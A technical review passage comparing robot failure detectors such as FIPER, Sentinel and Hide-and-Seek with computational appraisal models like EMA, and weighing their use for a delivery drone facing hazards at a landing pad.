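The consistency check separates harmless novelty from failure much better than comparing images does. In one simulation, two mobile robots had to close a box, and they succeeded 41% of the time with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors based on embeddings flagged all of those successes, while the consistency check flagged only 7% of them and caught 99% of the failures.

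However, a robot can make the same mistake consistently, for example by placing an object in the wrong spot or stopping halfway. In tests where most failures were of this type, the consistency check caught only 44% of the failures. Sentinel therefore also shows a vision-language model a video of the attempt so far, along with the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The times matter because a slow robot can look like a stalled one. With both parts running, Sentinel caught 93% of these failures, and its false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

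A model needs video to judge progress. In the box-closing tests, GPT-4o wrongly flagged every successful attempt when it saw only one image at a time, but only 9% when it saw video. It took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia argues that this delay is acceptable because a robot that has stopped making progress rarely needs immediate help. That is reasonable for a robot arm that has stalled over a table, but a drone landing on burning debris would keep making steady progress until it was too late to abort the landing.

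In tests with a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check detected 8 of 10 failures and the video check detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful attempts.

FIPER needs both of its signals to raise an alarm, while Sentinel needs only one. If each of two signals has a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm that needs both has a rate of at most 5%, while an alarm that needs only one can have a rate of up to 10%. Sentinel's approach can catch a failure that only one of its parts can detect, but it works only because both parts have few false alarms. FIPER's observation score flagged 55% of successful attempts by itself, so it would be of little use in a monitor like Sentinel.

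### When the policy can do many tasks

The FIPER paper also tested Sentinel's consistency check without the video check and got much worse results. It caught 9% of failures in sorting, 35% in stacking and 49% in pushing the T-shaped object. The paper attributes this to tasks with several good solutions. When a robot can go left or right, its sampled plans include both directions until it commits to one, so the plans sampled just before and just after that point differ even though nothing is wrong.

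Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring: the FIPER researchers added the consistency scores over the last 15 planning steps, whereas Agia adds them over the whole attempt. With the T-shaped object, Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 0.90, and the FIPER researchers report 0.71 using his recordings. They found that a running total can be more accurate but detects failures much later, mostly because failed attempts last longer and build up higher totals. A designer who needs early warnings should therefore be wary of the higher figure.

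*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested parts of both systems on vision-language-action models, which can attempt many different tasks. It compared those parts with its own detector, a small network trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures. Each label covers a whole attempt, so the network has to learn to identify when a failed attempt went wrong. The table gives balanced accuracy on simulated tasks withheld from training.

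| Detector | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of successive plans | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Random network distillation | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The signals in the first three rows perform close to guessing. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because it tests each signal separately and allows only 10 sampled actions per step, compared with at least 30 in the FIPER tests. Hide-and-Seek also has the advantage of learning from failures. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that signals that work for a robot with one task may not transfer to a robot with many. Examples of failure seem worth collecting when a robot can fail safely, such as by dropping a plastic cup.

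The vision-language model in the same tests had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek. However, the researchers counted an attempt as a failure if the model flagged even one frame, which made false alarms more likely because each extra frame was another chance to flag one by mistake.

In November 2026, the Munich group behind FIPER announced a robot that assesses whether it can perform a task, and stops and waits for help if it is unsure. According to idw's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), this assessment takes place inside the vision-language-action model that controls the robot. When the robot stops, a person guides it through the unfamiliar movement, and the researchers retrain the model on the situations where it was uncertain. They store each new skill in an adapter, a small addition to the model, so that learning it doesn't degrade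 older skills.

The main advance comes after an alarm, when the robot's uncertainty helps the researchers choose which examples to collect. They report that this reduces the necessary training by up to 20%. That figure doesn't measure how many failures the robot avoids or how often it stops unnecessarily. As with FIPER, a robot that stops only when it is unsure will carry on when it is confidently wrong.

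### Comparing futures with a world model

An agent with a world model can estimate the effect of a change on its goals directly. It simulates many possible futures, called rollouts, in which it follows its current policy. It does this once under ordinary conditions and once with the change included. In each rollout it adds up the rewards, which are numbers that express how good or bad each outcome is. The average total is the expected return, $J$. The relevance of the change is the difference:

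$$R=J(\pi,M_0)-J(\pi,M_1)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $M_0$ is the model of ordinary conditions and $M_1$ is the model with the change.

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 100 for a crash, and crashes in 2% of its ordinary landings. (A real crash rate would be far lower.) Its expected return from an ordinary landing is $0.98\times 10-0.02\times 100=7.8$.

| Change at the pad | Chance of a crash | Expected return | Relevance |
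|---|---|---|---|
| New poster | 2% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Wet surface | 5% | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Parked van | 90% | −89 | 96.8 |

The poster may have the highest novelty score of the three but is irrelevant to the task, while the van may be thoroughly familiar and still highly relevant. This approach doesn't need the policy to be uncertain, so it can detect a confident mistake. It could also deal with strong gusts that never trigger a novelty alarm, provided the agent runs the comparison regularly.

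The agent can use the same rollouts to estimate how urgent the situation is. It simulates carrying on for $k$ more steps and then switching to its best fallback, and repeats this for increasing values of $k$. The sooner the expected return starts to fall, the more urgent the situation is. If the drone is 30 metres above a parked van, is descending at 3 metres per second and must start climbing by the time it is 6 metres above the van, it can wait 8 seconds without losing anything. A language model that answers in 3 seconds would be worth consulting, but one that takes 19 seconds would not, unless the drone slowed its descent first.

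Rare disasters make these estimates noisy. With 100 rollouts for each case, the standard error of the difference between a dry pad and a wet one would be about 2.9 points, nearly as large as the true difference of 3.3. With 10,000 rollouts each, the standard error would be about 0.3. An agent can reduce the noise by using the same simulated gusts in both cases, so most of the random variation cancels out.

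Existing systems contain parts of this method. AESOP's planner simulates the drone's motion to check which fallbacks it can reach, but the language model judges the danger. Agia uses learned models to estimate the probability that each sequence of robot skills will succeed, then chooses the best one. Comparing such estimates from before and after a change would measure how relevant the change is to the task.

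Obtaining $M_1$ is the hard part. A world model trained without examples of fire may predict an ordinary landing on burning debris, and the computed relevance would then be zero. Someone must also assign values to the outcomes. If the rewards cover only the parcel and the drone, a landing that injures a bystander will count as a success in a rollout.

### What each approach needs in advance

| Approach | What the designer must supply | What it can miss |
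|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 10 to 50 successful attempts and a policy that can generate many samples | Confident mistakes |
| AESOP | Nominal observations, a set of fallbacks, a model of the robot's motion and a limit on response time | Familiar dangers, and anything missing from the description of the scene |
| Sentinel | 10 to 50 successful attempts, a description of the task and a time limit | Mistakes that look like progress |
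| Hide-and-Seek | Successful and failed attempts, with labels | Kinds of failure unlike those in its training data |
| Model rollouts | A world model that can represent the change, and a numerical value for each outcome | Changes that the model predicts wrongly, and harms without a value |

FIPER and Sentinel need the least preparation because they require only a few dozen successful attempts, which a team can record in a day or two. They suit a robot arm that works on a table, where most mistakes do little damage and a person can step in. Hide-and-Seek also needs recordings of failed attempts, which rules it out for drones except in simulation.

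For the delivery drone, AESOP is the best starting point of the five because it can draw on general knowledge about fire while preserving an escape route. The drone's designer should add regular rollouts for dangers that the drone's model already represents well, such as gusts and a low battery. These rollouts wouldn't have to wait for a novelty alarm or a language model.

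## Computing appraisal variables from an agent's goals and predictions

Psychologists have described what people evaluate when something happens to them, but rarely in enough detail for a programmer to reproduce the evaluation. For example, a theory may hold that a sense of power separates anger from fear without specifying how to calculate power from what a person knows and wants. Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026) still list the computation of appraisal variables among the significant challenges in building emotionally intelligent agents in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*.

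Several researchers have written working models of appraisal, mostly to give virtual characters believable emotions or to predict how people would feel. Anyone who borrows a formula from these models for a drone should therefore check what it measures and whether its result affects what the agent does.

### EMA: appraising beliefs and plans

EMA, short for Emotion and Adaptation, is a program for simulated people in training exercises. Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella based it on Smith and Lazarus's theory. Its input is a causal interpretation, which is a diagram of how the agent currently understands its past, its present and its possible futures. The diagram contains:

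- statements that are true or false, such as "the pad is clear", with a utility for each one the agent cares about
- actions, with the conditions they require, their possible effects and the probabilities of those effects
- links that show where one action makes another possible or prevents it
- the intentions of the agent and of others.

A single automatic process evaluates every statement in the diagram at once and repeats this whenever the diagram changes. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) defines the variables as follows.

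| Variable | How EMA determines it |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the statement have any utility, or could it affect one that does? |
| Desirability | Its utility, including any it inherits from its consequences |
| Likelihood | Its probability if it lies in the future, and otherwise 0 or 1 |
| Expectedness | Low if no known action could have caused the change |
| Causal attribution | Who performed the action, allowing for intention, foresight and coercion |
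| Controllability | Could an action open to the agent bring about or block the outcome? |
| Changeability | Could anything else reverse the outcome? |

*A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, an earlier account of the program by Gratch and Marsella, illustrates inherited utility with a simulated doctor. He gives a utility of −100, the lowest possible, to hastening a sick child's death. Approving morphine has no utility of its own, but it inherits −50 because it may lead to that outcome. In this version of the program, controllability is the probability that the most promising action will work. If a drone had a 60% chance of reaching a field and a 90% chance of reaching a car park, the controllability of a threatened crash would be 0.9.

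EMA then labels each pattern of values with an emotion. An undesirable outcome produces fear if it is uncertain and sadness if it is certain. It produces anger if another agent caused it and the appraising agent has some control. The strength of a fear depends on the harm's probability multiplied by its utility. EMA holds many appraisals at once. It adjusts their strength for the agent's mood, then responds to the strongest of those involved in its latest step of reasoning.

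The response is a coping strategy, which changes what the agent attends to, believes, wants or intends. These are some of them:

| Strategy | Effect | When EMA prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Seek information | Monitor an uncertain or unexpected statement | Control is high |
| Plan or act | Form an intention to improve the outcome | Control is medium or high |
| Avoidance | Move away from a threat | The threat is uncontrollable |
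| Procrastination | Put off an intention | Control is moderate or low, but circumstances may change |
| Resignation | Give up an intention | Control is low |
| Distancing | Reduce the utility of a threatened goal | Control is low |
| Wishful thinking | Reduce the probability of a bad outcome | Control is low |

### A pigeon flies into the room

Marsella and Gratch illustrate the whole cycle with an accident in their laboratory. While they were filming actors for a study of gestures, a pigeon flew in through the window. One actor raised her eyebrows, backed away and lifted her umbrella as if to hit the bird. She then lowered it and stepped forward to help, all within 2.6 seconds. The researchers gave EMA a description of the scene, and the simulation went like this:

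1. The agent hears a sound that no known action explains. This produces surprise, and the agent seeks information by turning towards the sound.
2. After 200 milliseconds it sees a bird approaching, which is also unexpected. It considers what the bird might do and adds an attack to the possible futures.
3. An attack could injure the agent. Hitting the bird with the umbrella would prevent this, but the bird is too close for a swing. Control is therefore low, the label is fear, and the agent backs away.
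4. After another 300 milliseconds there is room to swing. Control rises, so fear gives way to anger, and the agent plans to raise the umbrella and strike. The plan itself produces hope.
5. As the umbrella goes up, the bird becomes tangled in another actor's hair. The probability of an attack drops to zero. The bird may now be hurt, which the agent dislikes and can do something about, so it abandons the strike and helps.

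The appraisal rules stayed the same throughout. Fear turned to anger because stepping back changed one fact in the diagram, the distance to the bird. Marsella and Gratch conclude that appraisal can be instantaneous and that emotions take time to develop because seeing, reasoning and moving take time. On this view, Scherer's checks have a typical order only because some of the facts they need arrive later than others.

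The episode can't settle that disagreement. Marsella and Gratch themselves show that Scherer's sequence also fits the video, with surprise, fear, an aggressive stance and concern for the bird matching his four stages. They also acknowledge that they were free to choose the delays in milliseconds, and that one prediction looks wrong because EMA labelled the final reaction to the injured bird as anger, whereas the actor seemed sympathetic.

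Gratch and Marsella ran a more systematic test in *Evaluating a General Model of Emotional Appraisal and Coping*, using a questionnaire that asks people to imagine stressful situations as they unfold and comes with a profile of how healthy adults typically respond. In one simulated case, a friend has moved away, and the agent could make up for the loss by joining a club. They set the probability that the club would help at 66%, lowered it to 33% after some time had passed, and ended with either 0% or 100%. In another case, the loss had not yet happened, and its probability rose from 50% to 75%.

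According to the profile, people who feel less in control should do less to solve the problem and more to manage their feelings. Marsella and Gratch later reported good agreement between EMA and human responses. Agreement on this trend was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose probabilities that made control decline and had already programmed EMA to prefer emotional strategies when control is low.

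EMA is the most complete of these models for a designer because its appraisals change what the agent does. But some of its coping strategies would be dangerous in a drone. Wishful thinking, for example, would lower the drone's estimate of the probability of a crash when it had found no way to prevent one. A designer could keep information seeking, planning and avoidance, and leave out the strategies that alter beliefs or values to relieve distress.

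EMA also relies on someone to describe the relevant dangers beforehand. The simulated agent inferred a possible attack because the researchers had written a rule for that scene. A designer could perhaps use a language model to fill gaps in these descriptions, as in AESOP.

### Reading appraisals from an agent's lookahead

Many agents already calculate how good their prospects are when choosing an action. *Modeling Appraisal in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, by Si, Marsella and Pynadath, derives five appraisal variables from those calculations. It uses Thespian, a system for interactive stories in which each character is an agent with weighted goals and uncertain beliefs. A character chooses an action by looking a few steps ahead, including at how others will probably respond. It predicts their responses using mental models of them, which might include a 40% belief that the wolf wants to eat people.

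Two variables compare the agent's utility before and after an event:

$$\text{relevance}=\left|\frac{U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}\right|,\qquad \text{congruence}=\frac{U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}}{|U_{\text{before}}|}$$

Relevance measures the size of a change in the agent's utility relative to its starting utility, and congruence also shows whether the change was for better or worse. If eating someone adds 10 to a wolf's utility, the relevance is 10 for a hungry wolf that starts at 1, but only 1 for a wolf that starts at 10.

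Dividing by the earlier utility makes relevance unstable. In a simulated conversation, one character's greeting had a relevance of 30 billion to the listener, presumably because the listener's utility had been almost zero. Relevance also depends on where the designer sets the zero point. In the earlier rollout example, a parked van reduced a drone's expected return from 7.8 to −89, which gives a relevance of 12.4. Adding 100 points to every outcome would not change the drone's choices, but it would reduce the relevance to 0.9. The difference in expected return would still be 96.8.

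Accountability depends on whether the agent was coerced. The model first assigns responsibility to whoever performed the harmful action. It removes that responsibility if every alternative would have lowered the agent's utility and the chosen action did not. It then searches for someone who acted just before and could have avoided putting the agent in that position. Si and colleagues tested the model on a story in which a commander orders reluctant marksmen to shoot a prisoner. The marksmen face punishment if they refuse, so the model assigns full responsibility to the commander, which matches judgments that other researchers had collected from people.

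The rule can go wrong because it ignores how much utility an agent would lose. A marksman who would be fined slightly for refusing to shoot counts as coerced, but one who hates killing and would be executed for refusing doesn't count as coerced, because shooting also lowers his utility.

Control is the probability that things will return to at least their former level:

$$\text{control}=\sum_m P(m)\,\mathbb{1}\left[U_m\ge U_{\text{before}}\right]$$

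Here $m$ is one possible combination of mental models, and $U_m$ is the utility the agent foresees if that combination is correct. The bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In Little Red Riding Hood, after the wolf has eaten Granny, only the hunter can save her. Granny believes there is a 50% chance that he is close by and a 60% chance that his shot would kill the wolf, so her control is 30%. This is her chance of being rescued rather than control in the usual sense, since she can do nothing herself.

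Novelty measures how surprising another agent's choice is. The observer ranks the other agent's options from worst, with rank 0, to best, and computes

$$\text{novelty}(a_j)=1-\frac{e^{\text{rank}(a_j)}}{\sum_i e^{\text{rank}(a_i)}}$$

If the wolf picks the second best of five options, the formula gives 0.77, although Si and colleagues print 0.37. Even the best option scores 0.36. The formula uses only the options' ranks, so two options that are almost equally good for the wolf get very different scores. It also can't score an event that nobody chose, such as a gust of wind.

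How far an agent looks ahead can change its appraisals. When one character asked another a question, the relevance was 0 with one step of lookahead and 0.99 with two, because the agent needed the second step to predict that the listener would have a chance to reply politely. A drone that doesn't look far enough ahead could similarly appraise a low battery as irrelevant until it was nearly empty.

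Si and colleagues demonstrated the model on three short scenarios and didn't collect human ratings of their own. The appraisals label a character's state but don't influence its next action, which comes from what the researchers call "cold" reasoning. The researchers hoped to add that influence later.

### Appraisal as a by-product of learning

A reinforcement-learning agent can start without a model of the future and learn from experience how good each action is. *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, 2023) computes four of Scherer's appraisal checks from the corrections the agent makes as it learns.

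They describe a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. The agent keeps a value $q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each move to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, it applies temporal-difference learning:

$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')-q(s,a)\right]$$

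The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference to apply, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because reaching a state it already knows to be bad is enough to lower the value of the action that led there.

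One of their stories is about Tom, who is taking an important exam online when the page freezes. He knows little about computers. In the simulated version, an agent in the ordinary exam state has an 80% chance of reaching its goal, worth 10, and a 20% chance of a connection problem, which always leads to a failure worth −10. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting, and the problem carries no penalty of its own. After training, the exam state is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$ and the problem state −10. When the page freezes,

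$$\Delta=0.1\,[0-10-6]=-1.6$$

The four variables then follow.

| Variable | Formula | Tom's frozen page |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | 1 minus how often this action has led to this state | 0.8 |
| Goal relevance | Proportional to the size of $\Delta$, ignoring its sign | 1 after scaling |
| Conduciveness | $0.5+0.5\Delta$, with $\Delta$ first limited to between −1 and 1 | 0 |
| Power | Proportional to the average value of the available actions minus the lowest | 0, because there is only one action |

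These values match those that Zhang and colleagues report for the fear story. To infer emotions from such values, they trained a classifier on simulated examples of Scherer's published profiles. They also adjusted the classifier's sensitivity so that its confidence in the intended emotion roughly matched people's.

The researchers wrote 11 stories about people using technology, each designed to suggest one emotion, and compared the model's predictions with participants' answers. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in participants' answers that the model explains. The error is the root mean squared difference between the predictions and the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

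| Stories and task | Participants | R² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven varied stories, rate every emotion | 42 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Seven varied stories, match each to one emotion | 30 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Four stories about exam trouble, rate every emotion | 34 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Four stories about exam trouble, match each to one emotion | 34 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The four exam stories are the harder test because all of them are unpleasant and differ only in suddenness and power. For example, a beginner whose exam suddenly ends should feel despair, while an expert in the same position should feel rage. The R² of 0.29 is low partly because participants rated all four negative emotions similarly, which left little variation to explain. When participants had to match stories with emotions, they chose the intended emotion for the exam stories 66% of the time, compared with 87% for the seven varied stories.

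These results show that the formulas can produce the right profile from a suitable description of a task. They are weaker evidence that the formulas would work on a task designed for another purpose, because the researchers wrote both the stories and the simulated versions with the intended profiles in mind. For the happiness story, they raised the rewards during the last five training runs so that the ending would be better than expected.

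Some emotions also have identical or nearly identical profiles. Sadness and anxiety both have the values 0.2, 1, 0 and 0, while fear and despair differ by only 0.01 in suddenness. In the experiments, neither the participants nor the classifier had to choose between the two emotions in either pair.

The more serious problem for a drone is that relevance here measures how unexpected an outcome is, not how much is at stake. When Tom's frozen page leads to failure, the agent receives −10 exactly as it expected, so $\Delta$ is zero. The formulas then rate the failure as irrelevant, neutral and not at all sudden, the same values as in the boredom story. A drone falling towards a crowd would rate the impact as irrelevant if it had already predicted the crash. The size of $\Delta$ also depends on the learning rate, so an agent that learns more slowly would rate every event as less relevant.

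Power also has an odd meaning, since it depends on how much difference choosing well makes. An agent with two options worth −10 and −100 has a power of 45 before scaling, while an agent with two excellent options of equal value has none.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the appraisal variables after training, at a chosen point on a path they had fixed in advance. The variables describe the agent's state and don't affect its actions, although the learning they are derived from does.

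### Discrepancy and expected success

Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, built a model on a theory that the psychologist Agnes Moors developed as an alternative to appraisal theory. It predicts affect, meaning how good or bad a person feels, without naming emotions. The person compares the situation with a goal. If there is a discrepancy, they can change the goal, reinterpret the situation or act, and if they act they choose the option with the highest expected utility. Both the comparison and the choice contribute to affect:

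$$A=A_D+A_R,\qquad A_D=\begin{cases}v&\text{if }D=0\\-vD&\text{if }D>0\end{cases},\qquad A_R=\max_a\,(p_a v)$$

Here $D$ is the discrepancy, $v$ is the importance of the goal, and $p_a$ is the probability that action $a$ will lead to the goal. A distant goal therefore produces a negative feeling, but a weaker one if the agent has a good chance of reaching it.

In the corridor task, an agent walks five steps to a goal at position 5. Each step has a 90% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of dropping the agent into a trap. The goal has importance 1. An agent that knows about the trap starts with a $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ chance of success. An oblivious agent assumes it will certainly succeed.

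Hilpert and colleagues also varied how the agent perceives progress. In the binary version, every position except the goal has a discrepancy of 5. In the gradual version, the discrepancy falls from 5 at the start to 1 at the last step, and the trap counts as position −3, which makes its discrepancy 8. Their equations give these totals:

| Position | Binary, oblivious | Binary, informed | Gradual, oblivious | Gradual, informed |
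|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4 | −4.41 | −4 | −4.41 |
| One step from the goal | −4 | −4.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Trap | −5 | −5 | −8 | −8 |

In the gradual version, for example, the informed agent's total is $-5+0.59=-4.41$ at the start, $-1+0.9=-0.1$ one step from the goal, and $-8+0=-8$ in the trap. The totals fit the published description, in which affect stays flat for the oblivious agent in the binary version and rises for the others as they approach the goal.

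The model also separates two reasons why failure feels bad. Hilpert and colleagues call losing the chance of success "disappointment" and ending up further from the goal "loss". When an informed agent falls into the trap at the last step, its modelled feeling drops by 0.9 in the binary version, entirely from disappointment. In the gradual version it drops by 7.9, of which 7 comes from loss.

But these proportions come from the units. Expected utility runs from 0 to 1, while discrepancy runs up to 5 or 8 because of how the researchers numbered the positions. They acknowledge that discrepancy dominates the total as a result. If they had measured progress as a fraction of the corridor, the informed agent in the gradual version would have had a total of $-0.2+0.9=+0.7$ one step from the goal. With the same prospects, it would count as feeling good instead of slightly bad. Neither the sign nor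 the size of the total means much until someone fits the scales to human data.

The researchers also tested the model on throwing a die to get a six, where just learning that a throw was possible raised affect from −5 to −4.83. In both tasks the agent has only one action in each state, so affect can't change what it does. In the underlying theory, expected utilities contribute to affect and also select the action, but affect itself is a by-product. The researchers haven't yet compared the model with people's reports.

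### Four measures of coping with a parked van

All four models include something like coping potential, but they would produce very different results for a drone. The parked van lowers the expected return of landing from 7.8 to −89, with a 10% chance of success. Suppose that flying to the grassy field has a 98% chance of success but an expected return of only 2, because the parcel will be late.

| Model | Value | Reason |
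|---|---|---|
| EMA | Control of 0.98 over the crash and 0 over the delay | It appraises each outcome separately, and the field prevents only the crash |
| Si and colleagues | Control of 0 | No option restores the earlier 7.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Power of 45.5 before scaling | The average of 2 and −89 is far above −89 |
| Hilpert and colleagues | Expected utility of 0.1 | Only landing could still complete the delivery at this pad |

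EMA's pair of values is the most informative because it shows that the drone can protect itself but can't arrive on time. The last row shows the risk of giving an agent a single goal. If the drone's only goal were to deliver to this pad, landing on the van would be its best action. The theory allows several goals, so a designer could add one for avoiding damage, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each goal.

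Si and colleagues' definition of control becomes more useful if the designer replaces the earlier utility with the lowest acceptable utility. If any expected return of at least 0 is acceptable, the drone's control rises from 0 to 1, because it can fly to the field.

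## Limits of borrowing appraisal from human psychology

Four groups of researchers started from theories of human emotion and arrived at four different measures of coping potential for the same parked van. That difference, and psychologists' own disagreement about how emotions work, are reasons to ask how much a designer gains by borrowing from psychology.

### A disputed theory

Moors, in *Demystifying Emotions*, sorts theories of emotion into six families in psychology and six in philosophy, and appraisal theory is only one of these families. Her goal-directed theory moves the evaluation from the stimulus to the response. In appraisal theory, a person who evaluates an event as harmful and beyond their power becomes afraid and inclined to flee. In her theory, the person compares the available actions and flees because fleeing has the highest expected utility.

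"Relevant, obstructive and urgent" describes burning debris well enough, but the description is the same whether the drone's best response is to fly to the field, fly to the car park or hover. To choose, the drone has to evaluate the responses. Once it has compared every option, including landing as planned, it no longer needs a separate judgement of relevance, because it will land if landing is still the best option. The relevance check then serves mainly as a filter that saves computation.

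The two theories also have a lot in common. In *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes in Explaining the Effects of Emotion*, the appraisal theorists Stussi, Gaudré and Sander point out that both give goals a central role and include some evaluation of the stimulus. Moors's *Author Reply* (2026) responds to five commentaries, four of which resist her conclusion that psychologists can do without the concept of emotion. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) objects that she cannot easily explain recalcitrant emotions, such as the panic of an airline passenger who knows that flying is safe. Engineers don't want drones to have such emotions, so this objection gives them no reason to avoid her scheme.

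Lisa Feldman Barrett's constructionist theory is a deeper challenge. She holds that the brain constructs each emotion from bodily sensations and learned concepts, so "fear" is a label for many different states with no single mechanism behind them. On this view, appraisal variables describe what an emotional experience is like but don't cause it. If she is right, a machine couldn't produce fear by following Scherer's profile for it.

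The best defence of borrowing appraisal from psychology is that it can give engineers a useful checklist even if it is not a true theory of emotion. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) takes this approach. It avoids choosing between appraisal, constructionist and other theories, and considers only how emotion-like states could bias an agent's choice of action. *Computational Models of Emotion* (Marsella, Gratch and Petta) likewise argues that modellers needn't follow one theory strictly, but it warns against combining theories that contradict each other.

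This reply works, but a checklist that doesn't depend on the theory can't rely on the theory's evidence either. Lazarus's film experiments showed that interpretation changes how much stress people feel, but researchers would have to test drones to find out whether computing coping potential helps them land more safely.

### A theory without a calculation

Broekens and DeGroot, in *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal*, distinguish three kinds of description. A structural theory describes which appraisals go with which emotions, a process theory describes the mental operations that produce them, and a computational model is a set of algorithms that a machine can run. Programmers mostly start from structural theories and have to invent the rest. For example, many theories make blame a key variable, but as Marsella and colleagues point out, they rarely explain how a person decides who is to blame,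 which can itself be complicated.

These inventions make a model hard to test. Suppose a simulated character becomes angry in a situation where people report fear. The program may have a bug, the theory may be wrong, or the people may have reacted to something the experimenters didn't know about. Broekens and DeGroot argue that without a precise statement of the theory, nobody can tell which explanation is right, and the programmer may adjust the model until its behaviour looks right.

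They propose a notation based on sets, which traces an emotion through four steps:

$$W \xrightarrow{\;P\;} O \xrightarrow{\;A\;} V \xrightarrow{\;M\;} I$$

Perception processes $P$ turn the world $W$ into mental objects $O$. Appraisal processes $A$ give those objects values $V$ on the appraisal dimensions, and mediating processes $M$ turn the values into intensities $I$ of the emotion's components. The theorist must also specify when each process becomes active, whether it runs continuously, and whether its input is gradual or all-or-nothing.

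If a drone checks urgency only once after each alarm, a small fire that spreads while the drone is waiting will keep its original low urgency rating. An agent that appraises urgency can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on details such as how often it repeats the check.

In *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues judge that most theories of emotion are too imprecise or incomplete to program directly. They cite a book that lists 150 such theories and note that researchers have no agreed definition of emotion. They recommend breaking theories into their separate assumptions and restating those in a common language, without spending effort on theories that are probably false.

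Programming an appraisal theory replaces vague terms with exact formulas, but an exact formula can still be unsuitable. All four measures of coping potential were exact, and one of them would have favoured landing on the van. Marsella and colleagues argue that building a model exposes hidden assumptions, and a designer may welcome the freedom to choose a formula. But if the designer tries several formulas and keeps the one that prevents the most crashes, the choice is justified by the tests rather than by appraisal theory.

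### Names that promise too much

Borotschnig's definition of emotion-like control excludes any system that merely has a variable named "fear". Appraisal variables can also have misleading names. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with hazards such as lava, and changed their rewards to produce behaviour resembling seven psychological disorders, including anxiety and compulsive checking.

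At every step, these agents compute six appraisal variables, which help them estimate future reward. Two of the variables depend only on $p$, the probabilities that the policy gives to turning left, turning right and moving forward:

$$\text{certainty}=\frac{1}{1+H(p)},\qquad \text{novelty}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}[U\,\Vert\,p]}{1+\mathrm{KL}[U\,\Vert\,p]}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities, and $U$ gives each action the same probability. The novelty formula measures how far the agent is from choosing at random, and has no term for what the agent has met before. The situations in this table are invented, but the values are calculated from the formulas.

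| Situation | Action probabilities | Certainty | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor the agent has crossed thousands of times | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| A familiar junction with one fairly good exit | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| A strange room that leaves the agent undecided | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.48 | 0 |

The familiar corridor gets the highest novelty score, while the strange room gets zero. Certainty also rises with novelty in these cases, although a psychologist would expect unfamiliar situations to reduce certainty.

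The other names are also imprecise. Motivational relevance and goal congruence both measure how close the agent is to its goal, whether or not anything has happened. Coping potential is the share of threats outside the agent's field of view, so the agent can increase it by turning away from the lava, without becoming any better able to deal with it.

A name can mislead a researcher, as an experiment by Prasad shows. Prasad first tried to produce compulsive checking by penalising low certainty, but the agents checked less. Since "certainty" here means decisiveness, an agent can avoid the penalty by committing to an action without finding anything out. Prasad reported the failure and switched to giving agents a bonus for returning to a checkpoint. The bonus halves with each visit.

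The name of an appraisal signal can mislead readers even though the formulas are public and the agent's behaviour depends only on them. In the anxiety experiment, agents stopped using a risky route altogether when Prasad penalised low coping potential. They used it at least 80% of the time when Prasad shuffled the signal, replaced it with random numbers or penalised a different appraisal. The signal therefore contained information that affected the agents' choice of route. But it would have worked equally well under the name "no hazard in view", which nobody would have mistaken for a measure of what the agent can do about the hazard.

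According to *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019), appraisal features in learning agents are often standard aids to learning with a new name, such as an exploration bonus renamed "novelty". Such a bonus can be useful without any psychology. To check whether the psychological name fits, a designer can compute the variable for a few cases where the answer is obvious, as in the table above.

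### An agent's narrower concerns

People bring bodily needs, lasting attachments and social norms to every appraisal, whereas an agent has the objective someone gave it. A person who sees a child beside a burning landing pad cares about the child without being told to. Hilpert and colleagues describe human goals as a hierarchy, in which a concrete goal such as driving home for Christmas serves a more abstract one such as belonging. A drone that must deliver a parcel to that pad has the concrete goal without the human purposes behind it, so it can't work out that the child's safety matters more than the delivery.

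This difference affects some of Scherer's checks more than others. Novelty, cause, probability and urgency concern facts and predictions, so checking them requires only records and a world model. Checking coping potential also requires a list of the agent's possible actions. An agent can calculate goal relevance and conduciveness, but the results cover only what its objective includes, which is why it can ignore an injured bystander when evaluating a rollout. Pleasantness and internal standards hardly transfer, as the burning debris example showed.

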